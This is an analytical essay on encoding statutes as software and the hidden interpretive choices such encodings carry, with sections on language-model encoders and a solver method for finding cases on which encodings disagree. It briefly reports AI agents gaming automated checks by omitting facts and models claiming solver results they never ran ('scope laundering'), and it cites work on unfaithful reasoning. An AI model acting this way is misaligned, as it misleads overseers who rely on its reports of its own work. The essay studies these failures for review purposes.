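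These two rules were misreadings rather than interpretive choices, since no defensible reading of the law supported them. But they reached the public the same way a hidden choice would. Citron argues that programmers who change a rule while translating it are in effect making new rules, without the public notice and comment that US agencies must normally provide first. A cancer patient could have objected to an income limit proposed in a published draft, but could discover the one in the program only by being refused.

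### The case for encoding on purpose

Supporters of Rules as Code can accept all of this and still conclude that governments should encode more law, as long as they do it openly. In the inaugural lecture *Digitaal disciplineren anno 2026*, Lokin (2026) argues that government has long had no choice about automation, because a welfare state has too many rules and claimants for staff to apply the law by hand. Large Dutch agencies already make hundreds of thousands of decisions fully automatically. If encoders are going to interpret the law anyway, it is better to analyse the rules systematically and record the steps from each statute to the software.

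The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) says that separate encodings lead to duplicated work and inconsistent results, and asks whether governments will keep control over "the legal logic that governs digital state action". Some governments routinely encode law deliberately. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since 2018, and the French tax authority has encoded parts of its tax law in Catala, a programming language with built-in support for exceptions.

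Supporters first claim that deliberate encoding exposes ambiguity. The French team did find a wrong amount and a missing table, and the government corrected them. But a missing table is hard to overlook because the formula can't run without it. When a plain-looking word has a second possible reading, the code still runs, and an encoder working deliberately can still miss it.

They also claim that open encoding identifies the person or office whose reading of the law the program uses. This seems the stronger benefit. It gives Leo's father somebody to write to, and gives that person a reason to ask a lawyer before choosing a reading, though it doesn't make the reading correct.

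Critics may worry that legislatures will start writing laws to suit computers. Lokin quotes Stavros Zouridis, who asked as early as 2000 whether legislation was turning into a by-product of organisations and their IT. The French ministry that rewrites rules for CNAF partly supports this fear. But when a ministry rewrites a rule, the change appears in a published text that people can read and oppose, whereas a programmer can make the same change in the code without altering the text. Lokin proposes considering the software while drafting the law, or even while developing the policy behind it, because a legislature that leaves this until later will end up in a supporting role.

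### Law and code side by side

In the French housing project, a lawyer and a programmer worked together on a single document, which runs to 285 pages. Each piece of law appears next to the code that implements it, so a lawyer can check one article without searching through thousands of lines. The lawyer doesn't need to know how to program, but must be able to ask what a line does and whether the article supports it.

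Placing the code beside the legal text makes it easier to see what the code adds. If an article grants a benefit to "tenants" and the code beside it tests for a written lease, the lawyer can ask where that requirement came from. Omissions are harder to see, because the exception that protects tenants without a lease may be in another statute that neither the lawyer nor the programmer has opened. Even a visible difference can go uncorrected. The Catala handbook's mistake about people who earn exactly $10,000 appears beside the article it misstates.

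Some evidence supports the method. In the paper that introduced Catala, Merigoux and colleagues report encoding the entire calculation of French family benefits in about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. When they compared it with an existing version in OpenFisca, a widely used framework for encoding tax and benefit rules, they found a discrepancy. But a second encoding in any layout might have revealed it. They also report that lawyers received the language well, which is encouraging but doesn't show that those lawyers caught more hidden choices.

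In the bankruptcy study, most teams with a law student still built faulty tools. This is only weak evidence against having a lawyer read every line, because most of those students gave their partner an outline or a flowchart to follow.

A comparison with programs that already decide cases would help most. Merigoux (2023), in *Experience report*, notes that few academic projects have tried to replicate such a program. CNAF and the tax authority have each taken part in a proof of concept with Catala, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026). These trials show that the agencies are interested, but showing that the method works would require counting the choices that reviewers find with and without it.

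### Writing down the rejected reading

Side-by-side code still contains only the reading that won. A note can preserve the one that lost. For the retention rule with the missing "or", it might look like this:

- Reading used: either item on the list is enough to require deletion.
- Reading rejected: deletion requires both items.
- Reason: the opening paragraph refers to "no ground for deletion", which suggests that each item is a separate ground.
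- Files affected: those with an expired period or a request for erasure, but not both.
- Approved by: the ministry's legal department, 4 May.

This note makes the choice visible, so a hospital that disagrees knows what to argue, and the ministry knows which files to reopen if a court rules the other way.

Encoders also need a consistent reason for preferring one reading over another. A 2024 proposal draws on legal translation, where people have long disagreed about what a translation should be faithful to. *Fidelity to text* means staying as close as possible to the statute's words. *Fidelity to the legal instrument* means preserving the statute's intended legal effect, which requires reading it in context, much as in the Australian team's legal alignment procedure. *Fidelity to function* means considering what the code is for and who will use it.

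If a museum offers a discount to "families" and a grandmother arrives with two grandchildren, an encoder who is faithful to the text would leave the word undefined and have the cashier enter yes or no. One faithful to the legal instrument would look up the museum's founding rules and might find that the discount exists to bring in children, which favours the grandmother. One faithful to function would consider whether the code runs a ticket machine, which has to set a price, or a website, which can advise her to ask at the desk.

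If encoders declare one of these aims in advance, reviewers know what to check for. The declaration would also stop an encoder from being literal with one claimant and generous with the next. But the three aims can conflict, and the proposal can't determine which one a court would say should prevail. Following the text closely also hides more interpretive choices than it seems to, as the semicolon in the retention rule shows.

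The fidelity proposal is a theoretical argument, so the best practical evidence for notes comes from the Australian team that encoded the law on financial products. The team listed each doubt before the client resolved it, which shows that encoders can keep such a list in a commercial project. The list doesn't show how many doubts the team overlooked, because a note can record only a choice that somebody noticed, and encoders are unaware of many hidden choices.

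### Publishing the rule that runs

Anne Schuth and Eelco Hotting of the Dutch Digital Service want government to publish the rule exactly as executed. They observe that the statute behind a decision is public, while the rule that produces the decision "lives in databases, spreadsheets and bespoke software". Colpaert (2026), in *About rule languages and interoperability*, summarises the proposal in their position paper, *Rules as Executed*:

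1. An organisation writes an interpretation of the statute, article by article, in a format that legal professionals can read and a computer can run.
2. It publishes this interpretation.
3. It decides real cases with the published version.
4. Anyone who receives a decision can run the rule again and check the result.

The third step separates this from ordinary Rules as Code projects. If a ministry publishes a model that puts an income limit at €1,000 while its payment system still uses €950, the model matches the law but is useless for explaining a refusal. Using a single version for both publication and payments prevents this mismatch.

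Rerunning the rule would reveal a wrong income or an outdated limit, but not by itself a doubtful interpretation of the law, because Leo's father would get the same result as the town did. He would have to read the rule, notice that it uses only one address, and know that the law might allow more. A lawyer or an advice centre could do this for him and then use the finding for every other family in his position.

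Colpaert considers the technology the easy part. At present, policy officers, lawyers, analysts and developers each hold part of the interpretation, and nobody signs off the rule as it runs in code. The Dutch plan would require somebody to own the rule, and a change to the code would need the same approval as a change to a published policy. This addresses the missing authority, the second part of the hiddenness problem, more directly than side-by-side code does. The organisation would still have to add notes on the rejected alternatives.

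The software for the plan, RegelRecht, is open source. In early December 2026, its repository on code.overheid.nl contained a couple of dozen laws with test scenarios, along with an editor and several proofs of concept. Many of the scenarios come from explanatory memoranda, the official commentaries that accompany Dutch bills, which is a strength because the expected answers don't depend on the encoder's own reading. Colpaert reports that a colleague, Jos De Roo, loaded the public rules into different software and tested them against the project's scenarios without looking at its code. This suggests that outsiders can rerun the rules, but it is not yet evidence that claimants will do so, or that they will find bad readings when they do.

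The repository also shows that a choice can be public but sit where few lawyers would look. On 3 December, a developer changed how the program handles overrides, which are provisions that replace a result from another provision. The program now applies an override to earlier dates even if a later version of the law drops it, and applies an override added by a later version only from then on. If an override's article is missing from the version in force on the relevant date, the program ignores the override without a warning, whether the legislature repealed the article, renumbered it or had not yet inserted it. This is a scope choice about time, and it can affect any law that runs on the software. The developer explained it publicly and tested it on invented laws, and CNAF's supervisors cannot expect as much. But a lawyer reviewing a single article would never come across the choice, because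 it is part of the engine that runs all the laws.

RegelRecht's full collection holds about 22,000 files of Dutch legislation, far more than a small team could encode by hand. The project runs automated "enrichment" on these laws and keeps the results in separate branches, one of them named after the language model Claude. An official who approves a rule from such a branch may be the first person to consider the interpretation of the law it encodes.

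## Why a language model's choices are harder to review

An official who approves an encoding sees the same kind of formula whether a programmer or a language model wrote it. People who want stricter review for the model's version can offer five reasons:

- A model turns an unclear provision into one reading without marking that others were possible.
- The explanation it gives on request may not describe what led to that reading.
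- Fluent code that runs tempts people to check it less.
- One model can encode thousands of provisions and carry the same habit into all of them.
- Different models may make the same mistake, so comparing them will not always reveal it.

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports the first reason fairly well and the others only in part.

### Assumptions that nobody marked

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to find library books that a law prohibited for depicting "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, but a plain "yes" or "no" conceals this. Courts and agencies also have to settle on one meaning, but the paper argues that they follow a known procedure, sign their reasons and face appeals, while a model's answer usually comes with none of these safeguards. The paper is conceptual, so it explains how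 the problem arises but does not measure how often it does.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, measured something close to it in contracts. They gave five models a clause from a real non-disclosure agreement and a statement about it, and asked whether the clause guaranteed the statement, contradicted it or left it open. The instructions told the models to assume nothing beyond the text. One clause lets the recipient use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". This limits the recipient to purposes stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. The clause alone doesn't establish that it does, though it is easy to assume.

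With a plain prompt, each model treated an open statement as guaranteed in between 12 and 30 per cent of all its answers. The models returned only a label, so their answers did not state the assumption behind it. People also find it hard to tell guaranteed statements from open ones. Two annotators agreed on 81 per cent of the examples, and most of their disagreements were about this distinction.

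In another part of the study, the models had to translate the clauses into logic and write out any assumptions from the contract's context. The translations still left out assumptions that the conclusions needed and included others with no basis in the text. One clause only required the parties to return materials on request, but its translation included rules about duties that survive the end of the contract.

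### A medical exception that reached the HR department

In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had AI agents encode the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. A drafting agent wrote a scenario with a yes-or-no question, a rule and the facts the rule needed. Four other agents scored the result for realism, format, logic and law, and the drafting agent revised its work until the average score passed 70 out of 100. From the 400 samples that passed, people picked 120 with clear facts and little ambiguity. Six annotators sorted these into good and bad cases, and a legal expert reviewed the results.

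In one example, SteelForm, a fictional manufacturer, pays an outside medical service to check whether its machine operators are fit for work. The regulation lets health professionals process medical data for this purpose. SteelForm's HR department then asks for the workers' anxiety scores and details of their medication. The encoding treats the whole health programme as a single operation, so it applies the medical service's exception to HR as well and wrongly allows HR to store and use the data. The law requires a separate assessment of each organisation and purpose, and HR has no exception of its own.

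A reviewer who compared the rule with the regulation would find the medical exception in the right place. But it would be hard to notice that the encoding has no atom for who is using the data. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to such "abstraction choices", meaning decisions about which distinctions to keep, rather than to faulty logic.

In another case, Nina asks a company to send her data to a competitor. The encoding makes a completed identity check a condition of her right to the data, so until the company finishes the check, the program's output is that she has no right. In law, she already has the right, and only the transfer has to wait.

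The automated reviewers helped little, since they had passed these cases. Agents also sometimes got the expected answer by cheating. If the right answer was "no", the agent that extracted facts could leave them all out, and the rule would return "no" because nothing had triggered it.

Nguyen and colleagues don't name the model behind the agents or report how many of the 120 cases were bad, so the study identifies kinds of failure but gives no error rate. They chose cases with little ambiguity, which probably excluded many provisions on which lawyers disagree. SteelForm's case is a plain mistake rather than a defensible reading, but a hidden interpretive choice could enter an encoding the same way, when the encoder drops a distinction.

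### Asking the model why

Suppose an official asks why a model put `OR` into the data-retention rule with the missing connective. The model cites the phrase "no ground for deletion", which is a reasonable argument. But it may have produced the `OR` for another reason, for example because the sample encoding in its instructions contained one. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a model's written reasoning as faithful if the information in the prompt reaches the answer through that reasoning, and unfaithful if the information bypasses it.

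Researchers often test this by planting a hint in a question, such as "the answer is C". If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is unfaithful. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned such hints about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to reason are more faithful than others, but still far from reliable.

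Studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggest that a model's stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model may need it to work through a tax rule with six exceptions, but probably not to choose between `AND` and `OR` at a semicolon, so its account of that choice deserves less trust. *Lie to Me* (2026) also notes that reasoning that appears faithful can still omit a key factor.

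Planted hints are very different from ordinary requests. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead collected unexpected behaviour from real conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one conversation, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program with a function for random numbers. In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared only once in 30 attempts. The original names had caused the mistake, and the name of an atom might cause similar ones.

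Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether models can predict their own behaviour better than an outsider can. They trained two small models on records of how each one's answers changed when someone edited the prompt. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did after training on the same records. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help Claude Opus 4.8 make such predictions either. The question is still open, since Mayne and colleagues argue in another 2026 paper that models' explanations do help predict what the models will do.

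For a single provision, the cause of a reading doesn't seem to matter, because courts judge a reading by the arguments for it, and the argument from "no ground for deletion" is equally good whoever makes it. But the official may also want to know what the model will do with the next provision. If the sample encoding caused the `OR`, the model may also add an `OR` to the next list without a connective, even where the rest of the statute supports the opposite reading.

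In one way, a model's choices are easier to review than a person's. A reviewer can easily have a model encode the same clause thirty times with one word changed and no memory of the earlier attempts, which is impossible with a programmer. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation at one or two dollars.

A model may also misreport what it did. Wang and colleagues asked the models to classify their logical translations by running a solver. The models often reported a result without running the solver, and the solver returned a different result when the researchers ran it. This happened in 15.3 per cent of cases with GPT-OSS-120B and in 52.5 per cent with Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6 per cent if Qwen's invalid code is left out. The researchers call this "scope laundering". An office can avoid the problem by running the solver itself.

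### Code that runs and looks right

In January 2024, James Wiles asked GPT-4 to translate four English rules into code, and GPT-4 also wrote the tests. One rule requires people to leave the room if they are not wearing a tie or if they are blond. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) reports the results, including three errors that went unnoticed at the time.

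| Person | Wearing a tie? | Blond? | Correct verdict | Program's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | yes | no | may stay | must leave |
| Bob | no | yes | must leave | must leave |
| Charlie | no | no | must leave | must leave |
| Diana | yes | yes | must leave | must leave |

The program told everyone to leave, whatever the facts. Three of the four tests happened to expect that answer, so the results looked healthy.

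Another rule requires a secretary to note down whatever their manager has to do. The program required Laura to note down Dave's task, although GPT-4 had written in a comment beside the test that Dave was not a manager, because the code only checked whether the task appeared on a list. A third rule requires satellites to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The program measured distance along the Earth's surface, so it would have treated a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station as zero kilometres away.

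Wiles ran the programs, read their output and accepted all three, noticing the errors only while preparing the 2026 paper. An error in a warm-up example was easier to catch, because the code called a function that doesn't exist.

This is the most direct evidence that runnable code attracts less scrutiny, but it is limited. It comes from one person, four sentences and an old model, with no hand-written code for comparison. Wiles also made mistakes without GPT-4's help, such as a test that reported failure when the program was right. To show that fluency itself makes reviewers less careful, researchers would have to give reviewers the same faulty rule as polished code and as a rough draft, and compare how many errors they find.

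### A familiar shape with different answers

Reviewers might feel safer if a generated encoding resembles one that officials already trust. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, tested how far reviewers can rely on this resemblance. He took 95 expert-written decision models from a Dutch government website where people can check whether they need a permit for a building or an environmental activity. GPT-5.1 then generated five versions of each decision model from the legal text with each of four kinds of prompt, for a total of 1,900 versions.

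Graus could run the official and generated versions on the same facts only when the prompt had specified the inputs and outputs in advance. This was the case for 58 of the decision models, with 13,080 combinations in total. On average, the two versions gave the same answer 51 to 53 per cent of the time. The figure was about 60 per cent for models that check whether an application or notification is complete. Those models return only true or false, so random guessing would have matched the official answer half the time.

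One official model checks whether somebody has submitted the required information about a wind turbine's noise. The generated version scored 0.85 out of 1 for structural similarity to it, but gave the same answer for only 30 per cent of the combinations of inputs. The generated model for an alarm system permit scored only 0.37, but all its answers matched the official ones because the steps GPT-5.1 had removed made no difference to the result. Among generated models with a similarity of at least 0.5, 36 per cent gave the official answer less than half the time. A reviewer who compares only structure could therefore approve the turbine model and reject the alarm model.

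The average probably understates GPT-5.1's ability. Graus switched off its step-by-step reasoning, and rare combinations of facts counted as much as common ones. Of the 24 official models that determine whether an activity needs a permit or a notification, 17 contained a placeholder that was always false. Excluding those 17 raised agreement for this type from about 43 to 57 per cent. In half of the 58 cases, the best of five attempts matched at least 90 per cent of the official answers, but someone encoding a new law would have no official answers to show which attempt was best.

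### A standard that is also an interpretation

When a generated model of a law disagrees with the official one, the official one may be wrong. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, found this problem with an Australian telecommunications code. They had eight language models from OpenAI and DeepSeek translate its rules on complaints into defeasible deontic logic, which adds obligations, permissions and prohibitions to the logic of rules and exceptions. They compared the results with an earlier encoding by experts. In one set-up, 29 of the 36 rules that GPT-4o produced fully matched the experts' rules.

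Under one provision, a phone company must explain how it prioritises complaints if a customer either is unhappy with how long a complaint is taking or asks for urgent treatment. The experts had encoded only the first condition. Some models encoded both, and the scoring method counted their extra rules as errors. It was also unclear how many rules this part of the standard contained. The researchers who first used it had reported 36, while Horner and colleagues counted 52.

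Their more basic point is that every encoding is an interpretation and only courts can settle which one is right, so in some legal systems a true standard can't exist. Accuracy scores in this field therefore measure agreement with particular people. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (Singhal and Breaux, 2025) reports that generated Python code for the data-breach laws of 13 US states passed 89.4 per cent of its tests. The tests compare the code with the researchers' own annotations, so a model would pass by repeating an annotator's doubtful choice and fail by making a better one.

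The lack of a standard doesn't make every reading acceptable. Anyone who reads the telecommunications provision can see that it has two conditions.

### One habit or many

Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal estimates that an experienced person can encode four or five pages of law a day. A model could work through the 22,000 files in the Dutch collection far faster. Suppose it tends to read a list with no "and" or "or" as "any one is enough", and 300 provisions contain such a list. It could read all 300 that way, and, as with two copies of the park program, there would be no disagreement to alert an official.

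The danger depends on the model being consistent, but models often aren't. Horner and colleagues fixed every setting that should make a model give the same output each time, and the output still varied. Graus changed only the sample encoding between attempts. For 19 of the 58 decision models, at least one attempt gave the official answer every time, but the average was far lower. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports that models' answers to legal interpretation questions are unstable when researchers vary the wording but keep the content as constant as they can.

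Inconsistency between encodings also causes errors. The models in the telecommunications study called the same condition `resolveIn15Days` in one place and `resolvedBy15Days` in another, and a program treats these as unrelated facts. They also encoded a rule that lets a company close a complaint after complying with certain other clauses, but their encodings of those clauses never produced the atom that the rule required. Even if a company complied with all of them, the program would not let it close the complaint on that ground.

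A habit may also appear only under certain conditions. Karvonen and colleagues found a model that replaced a user's data with a sine wave when converting code to MATLAB, a language for scientific computing. It did the same with other MATLAB requests, but never with R or JavaScript. An official who sampled only housing law would miss a habit that appeared only in tax provisions.

As with the error in Universal Credit, though, a consistent habit is fairly easy to correct once someone finds it, because an office can search for every provision of the same form and re-encode them all.

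### When the models agree

Comparing several models helps an office little if they all tend to err in the same direction, as they did with plain prompts in the study of non-disclosure agreements. The table gives the share of all answers in which each model treated an open statement as guaranteed ("added") or a guaranteed one as open ("missed").

| Model | Plain prompt: added | Plain prompt: missed | Reasoning over logic: added | Reasoning over logic: missed |
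|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3% | 2.5% | 8.9% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1% | 9.8% | 2.9% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4% | 6.5% | 7.4% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9% | 1.3% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4% | 4.2% | 18.8% | 6.7% |

Whether a model adds guarantees more often than it misses them depends on the method as well as the model. In tests by Wang and colleagues, all five models added guarantees more often than they missed them with the plain prompt. When the models first translated the text into logic, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS missed guarantees more often than they added them, and when an actual solver did the last step, all five did. These figures don't support the paper's description of added guarantees as the main error across all models and methods. The percentages also don't show whether the models failed on the same clauses, which matters most to someone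 comparing them.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that models might converge because a few large companies develop them and many products run on the same ones. They also cite evidence of divergence, in which a panel of models applied principles that Anthropic had written for its own model and disagreed about what benefits humanity in 85 per cent of scenarios. The nine models that encoded the police exception in the EU's AI Act also disagreed. Disagreement between models is therefore a good reason to look at a provision again, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the reading is right, since the models may share an assumption.

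### Mistakes and disputes

Supporters of AI encoders can fairly reply that human programmers rarely leave reasons either, and that none of the nine programmer teams in the bankruptcy study noticed that "undue hardship" was ambiguous. An office can also have a model list other readings of every provision for almost nothing, while few programmers would do this for a thousand sections. A model asked about the retention rule would very likely mention both `AND` and `OR`. The list may be incomplete, as the missing assumptions in the contract study suggest, but it would still give the official more to review than most programmers do.

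Newer models also make fewer plain mistakes. In the contract study, 28.7 per cent of the solver code from Llama 3.1 8B (2024) was still invalid after three rounds of repairs, compared with none from Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026). The strongest models now available are better than any of the encoders in these studies. They should take into account that satellites differ in altitude, and should be much less likely to give SteelForm's HR department the workers' anxiety scores. In both cases, existing material shows that the encoder was wrong.

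No such material settles the retention rule. A more capable model might argue more persuasively for one reading, but it can't find a decision the legislature never made. As plain mistakes become rarer, disputes of this kind will probably account for a larger share of the bad verdicts. Reviewers who have seen many correct encodings may also be less likely to question the next one.

To direct lawyers' attention, Wang and colleagues suggest that future work use a solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change an answer. A lawyer would then decide whether to accept them. For the non-disclosure agreement, the lawyer would only have to check whether it states the purpose of the disclosure. The method depends on the encoding containing the right atoms. It would not lead a lawyer to ask who was using SteelForm's medical data, because the encoding has no atom for that.

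## A method for finding the cases on which encodings disagree

A lawyer who suspects that an encoding hides an interpretive choice can have somebody else encode the same provision and look for cases on which the two encodings return opposite verdicts. Vernie and Grabmair automated this search in their study of nine language models. A solver can also generate cases from a single encoding, and Goutagny and colleagues used one to produce 186,390 tests for a Catala version of French housing benefit in less than seven hours. But a lawyer who spent one minute on each would need nearly two working years to check them, and most of the tests would probably raise no legal question. When two encodings return opposite verdicts on a case, the lawyer has a reason to examine it, because either at least one encoding is wrong or the law is open to dispute.

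### From the statute to a set of common inputs

Vernie and Grabmair chose ten provisions of EU law. Each of the nine models received the text of an article and the legal consequence to test, and returned a tree of conditions joined by `AND`, `OR` and their negations. Vernie and Grabmair instructed the models to include only enough detail to assess individual cases, but did not prescribe how to name or divide the conditions. One tree might contain "erasure request" where another has "application to delete", and a solver would treat these as unrelated facts.

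A language model therefore matches the trees by reading all nine along with the article and grouping the nodes that play the same legal role. A group may hold at most one node from each tree, and a node without a counterpart gets its own group. A program then checks that every node appears in exactly one group, that all the roots share a group, and that no condition is underneath itself. The program can't check whether the nodes in a group mean the same thing.

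For each pair of trees, the method uses the deepest matched nodes as the common inputs. In the data-retention rule with the missing "or", these are the legal basis (*b*), the expired period (*p*) and the erasure request (*e*). Encoding B's two channels for making a request have no counterpart in encoding A, so the method removes them and treats the request as a single yes-or-no fact in both trees.

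Vernie and Grabmair first tried to find one set of inputs for all nine trees. Such a set has to leave out any input that even one tree lacks, which erased the disagreements they wanted to study, so they switched to comparing the trees two at a time.

They also measure how much of two trees such a comparison takes in, which they call coverage. For each tree, they calculate the share of nodes that lie at or above the common inputs. All five nodes of encoding A do, but only five of the seven in encoding B do, because of the two channels. Coverage is the geometric mean of the two shares, here the square root of 1 × 5/7, or about 0.85.

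### Finding every edge case

The solver can now compare the two formulas:

- Encoding A: `b AND NOT (p OR e)`
- Encoding B: `b AND NOT (p AND e)`

From these it builds the disagreement function, a formula that is true when exactly one of the two encodings gives "yes", which here means that the hospital may keep the file. In this example it is true when there is a legal basis and exactly one ground for deletion:

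`b AND ((p AND NOT e) OR (e AND NOT p))`

Each half of the bracket, together with *b*, is a prime implicant of this function. A prime implicant is a set of facts that guarantees that the encodings disagree, whatever the other facts are, and that no longer does so if any one fact is removed. Another prime implicant of the same function may contain fewer facts. The edge cases in the earlier examples are prime implicants.

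The solver finds them in a loop:

1. Search for a combination of facts on which the encodings disagree and which no earlier edge case covers. If there is none, stop.
2. Pick out a smaller group of these facts that is already enough to force the disagreement.
3. Try removing each remaining fact, and put it back if the encodings could then agree.
4. Record the result as an edge case, exclude every combination that it covers, and start again.

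To test whether a set of facts forces the encodings to disagree, the solver searches for a case that contains those facts and on which the encodings agree. If no such case exists, the facts are sufficient for disagreement. Suppose the solver first finds a disagreement on a file with a legal basis, an expired period and no request for erasure. It removes each of the three facts in turn and finds each time that the encodings could then agree, so it keeps all three. In the second round, it finds a disagreement on a file with a request and an unexpired period. In the third, it finds no further disagreement and stops.

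With only three inputs, each edge case covers a single row of the table. If the rule had 17 more conditions that did not affect the dispute, the table would have over a million rows. The encodings would disagree in 262,144 of them, but the solver would still return the same two edge cases.

The method also reports the deepest matched node at which the facts force different values in the trees. In the retention rule, this is the node for deletion, where one tree has `OR` and the other has `AND`. Because many edge cases are variations on the same dispute, Vernie and Grabmair grouped them and selected 148 for the ten provisions. A language model turned each into a story of two to six sentences ending in a question, such as whether a hospital may continue to keep a patient's records. At ten minutes each, a lawyer could read them all in about 25 hours.

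### What the nine models produced

Each of the ten provisions had nine encodings, which form 36 pairs, for a total of 90 encodings and 360 pairs. Vernie and Grabmair set aside the pairs with coverage below 0.4, because most of these were equivalent only in the trivial sense that their trees shared almost no inputs on which their outputs could differ.

Of the 304 remaining pairs, about half were logically equivalent, meaning that they gave the same verdict for every combination of the common inputs. Two models are very unlikely to agree like this by luck, since five yes-or-no inputs allow more than four billion different rules. But the other pairs differed, so an office that asked one model for an encoding could often have received a different rule from another.

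The rate at which each model disagreed with the others ranged from 32 to 71 per cent of pairs. Vernie and Grabmair warn against reading these figures as a ranking. If eight models made the same mistake and the ninth read the provision correctly, the ninth would disagree with every other model and have the worst score.

Equivalence also applies only to the inputs that the encodings share. Encodings A and B could both have `OR` at the semicolon and count as equivalent, yet define a request differently, because the comparison leaves out B's two channels. The method is therefore better at finding scope choices, such as a misplaced `AND`, than definitional choices below the shared nodes.

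### Why similar trees can give different verdicts

Vernie and Grabmair found almost no relationship between the trees' coverage and the number of edge cases. The correlation was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The number of edge cases per pair ranged from one to 58,283.

Coverage depends on which concepts two trees share, while the verdict also depends on the operators that join them. If one encoding refuses a permit on any of ten grounds and another requires all ten, their nodes match perfectly, but they agree on only two of the 1,024 combinations, the one with no grounds and the one with all ten. Conversely, `NOT (p OR e)` and `(NOT p) AND (NOT e)` have different layouts but always give the same result. Graus found both patterns in the Dutch permit rules. Of the generated models that matched the official answers at least half the time, 39 per cent had low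 structural similarity to the official version. High coverage also gives the solver more inputs to vary, so disagreements can appear in more places.

A single disagreement can produce many edge cases. Suppose a grant requires one document from each of four lists of ten, and two encodings differ only on whether the applicant also needs a stamp. They disagree about anyone who has the four documents but no stamp. The documents can be chosen in 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 ways, so the solver returns 10,000 edge cases. The count can also depend on the order in which the solver tries to remove facts, since the search doesn't guarantee the shortest possible list. Vernie and Grabmair fix this order, so a second run gives the same list.

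### Mistakes that every encoding shares

The search returns nothing when both encodings make the same mistake. In the dispute over Maria's gym contract, it exposed Kimi K2.5's wrong operator but not the error that Kimi and GLM-5.1 shared, which Vernie and Grabmair found by reading the trees. Engineers faced this problem long before language models in N-version programming, where they run several separately written versions of a program and accept the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson point out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that the gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

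Language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent.

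This is a strong argument against letting models vote on the meaning of a statute, but a weaker one against comparing their answers. All 15 models answered 95 of the questions correctly, and all 15 missed only five. On the other 205, some models were right and some were wrong. Checking every question on which the models differed would therefore have covered at least 205 of the 210 questions that at least one model got wrong. However, the list of questions to check would have been long, at two-thirds of the test.

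These figures may not carry over to encodings. A multiple-choice question has only three wrong answers, so two models are likely to choose the same one by chance at times, while people or models can encode a long article wrongly in hundreds of ways. Some of the shared errors also came from flaws in the questions. Two of the ten hardest required a government resolution that the models had not received, and one contained an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

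Using only the best models may not prevent shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. On a test where random wrong answers would match a third of the time, pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97 per cent of the time. Models from different developers are probably a better choice than two versions of one model, but their errors were still correlated.

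Since the nine models were given only the article, they may also have agreed on a reading that another article rules out. An office applying the method to a real statute could remove much of this weakness by giving the models the related texts as well.

### What the matching can get wrong

The solver is exact, but it starts from groups of nodes that a language model put together. Suppose the model groups "the patient requests erasure" with "the patient objects to the processing". A patient can do one without the other, so the solver would compare two different rules as though they had the same input. If the model instead fails to match two nodes that mean the same thing, the solver lacks a common input and may miss a real disagreement.

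Vernie and Grabmair tested several models as matchers and chose the most consistent one, though they noted that a matcher can be consistently wrong. They checked its groupings by hand and found most of them accurate, but it sometimes put nodes that belonged together in separate groups.

One way to avoid matching is to give every encoder the same atoms from the start. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) did this with Virginia's driving laws. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote a list of 352 atoms. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 then each encoded 108 sections twice, once with low randomness and once with high. All four encodings were equivalent for only 25 per cent of the sections. The figure was 86.7 per cent for a set of robot instructions, which averaged nine words, against 273 for the driving laws.

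The 25 per cent isn't directly comparable with the half that Vernie and Grabmair found, because it requires four encodings to agree instead of two and the driving rules also had to capture the order of events. But plenty of disagreement remains even when everyone uses the same atoms. A drawback of the shared list is that whoever writes it makes the definitional choices for everyone, so comparing the encodings won't reveal those choices.

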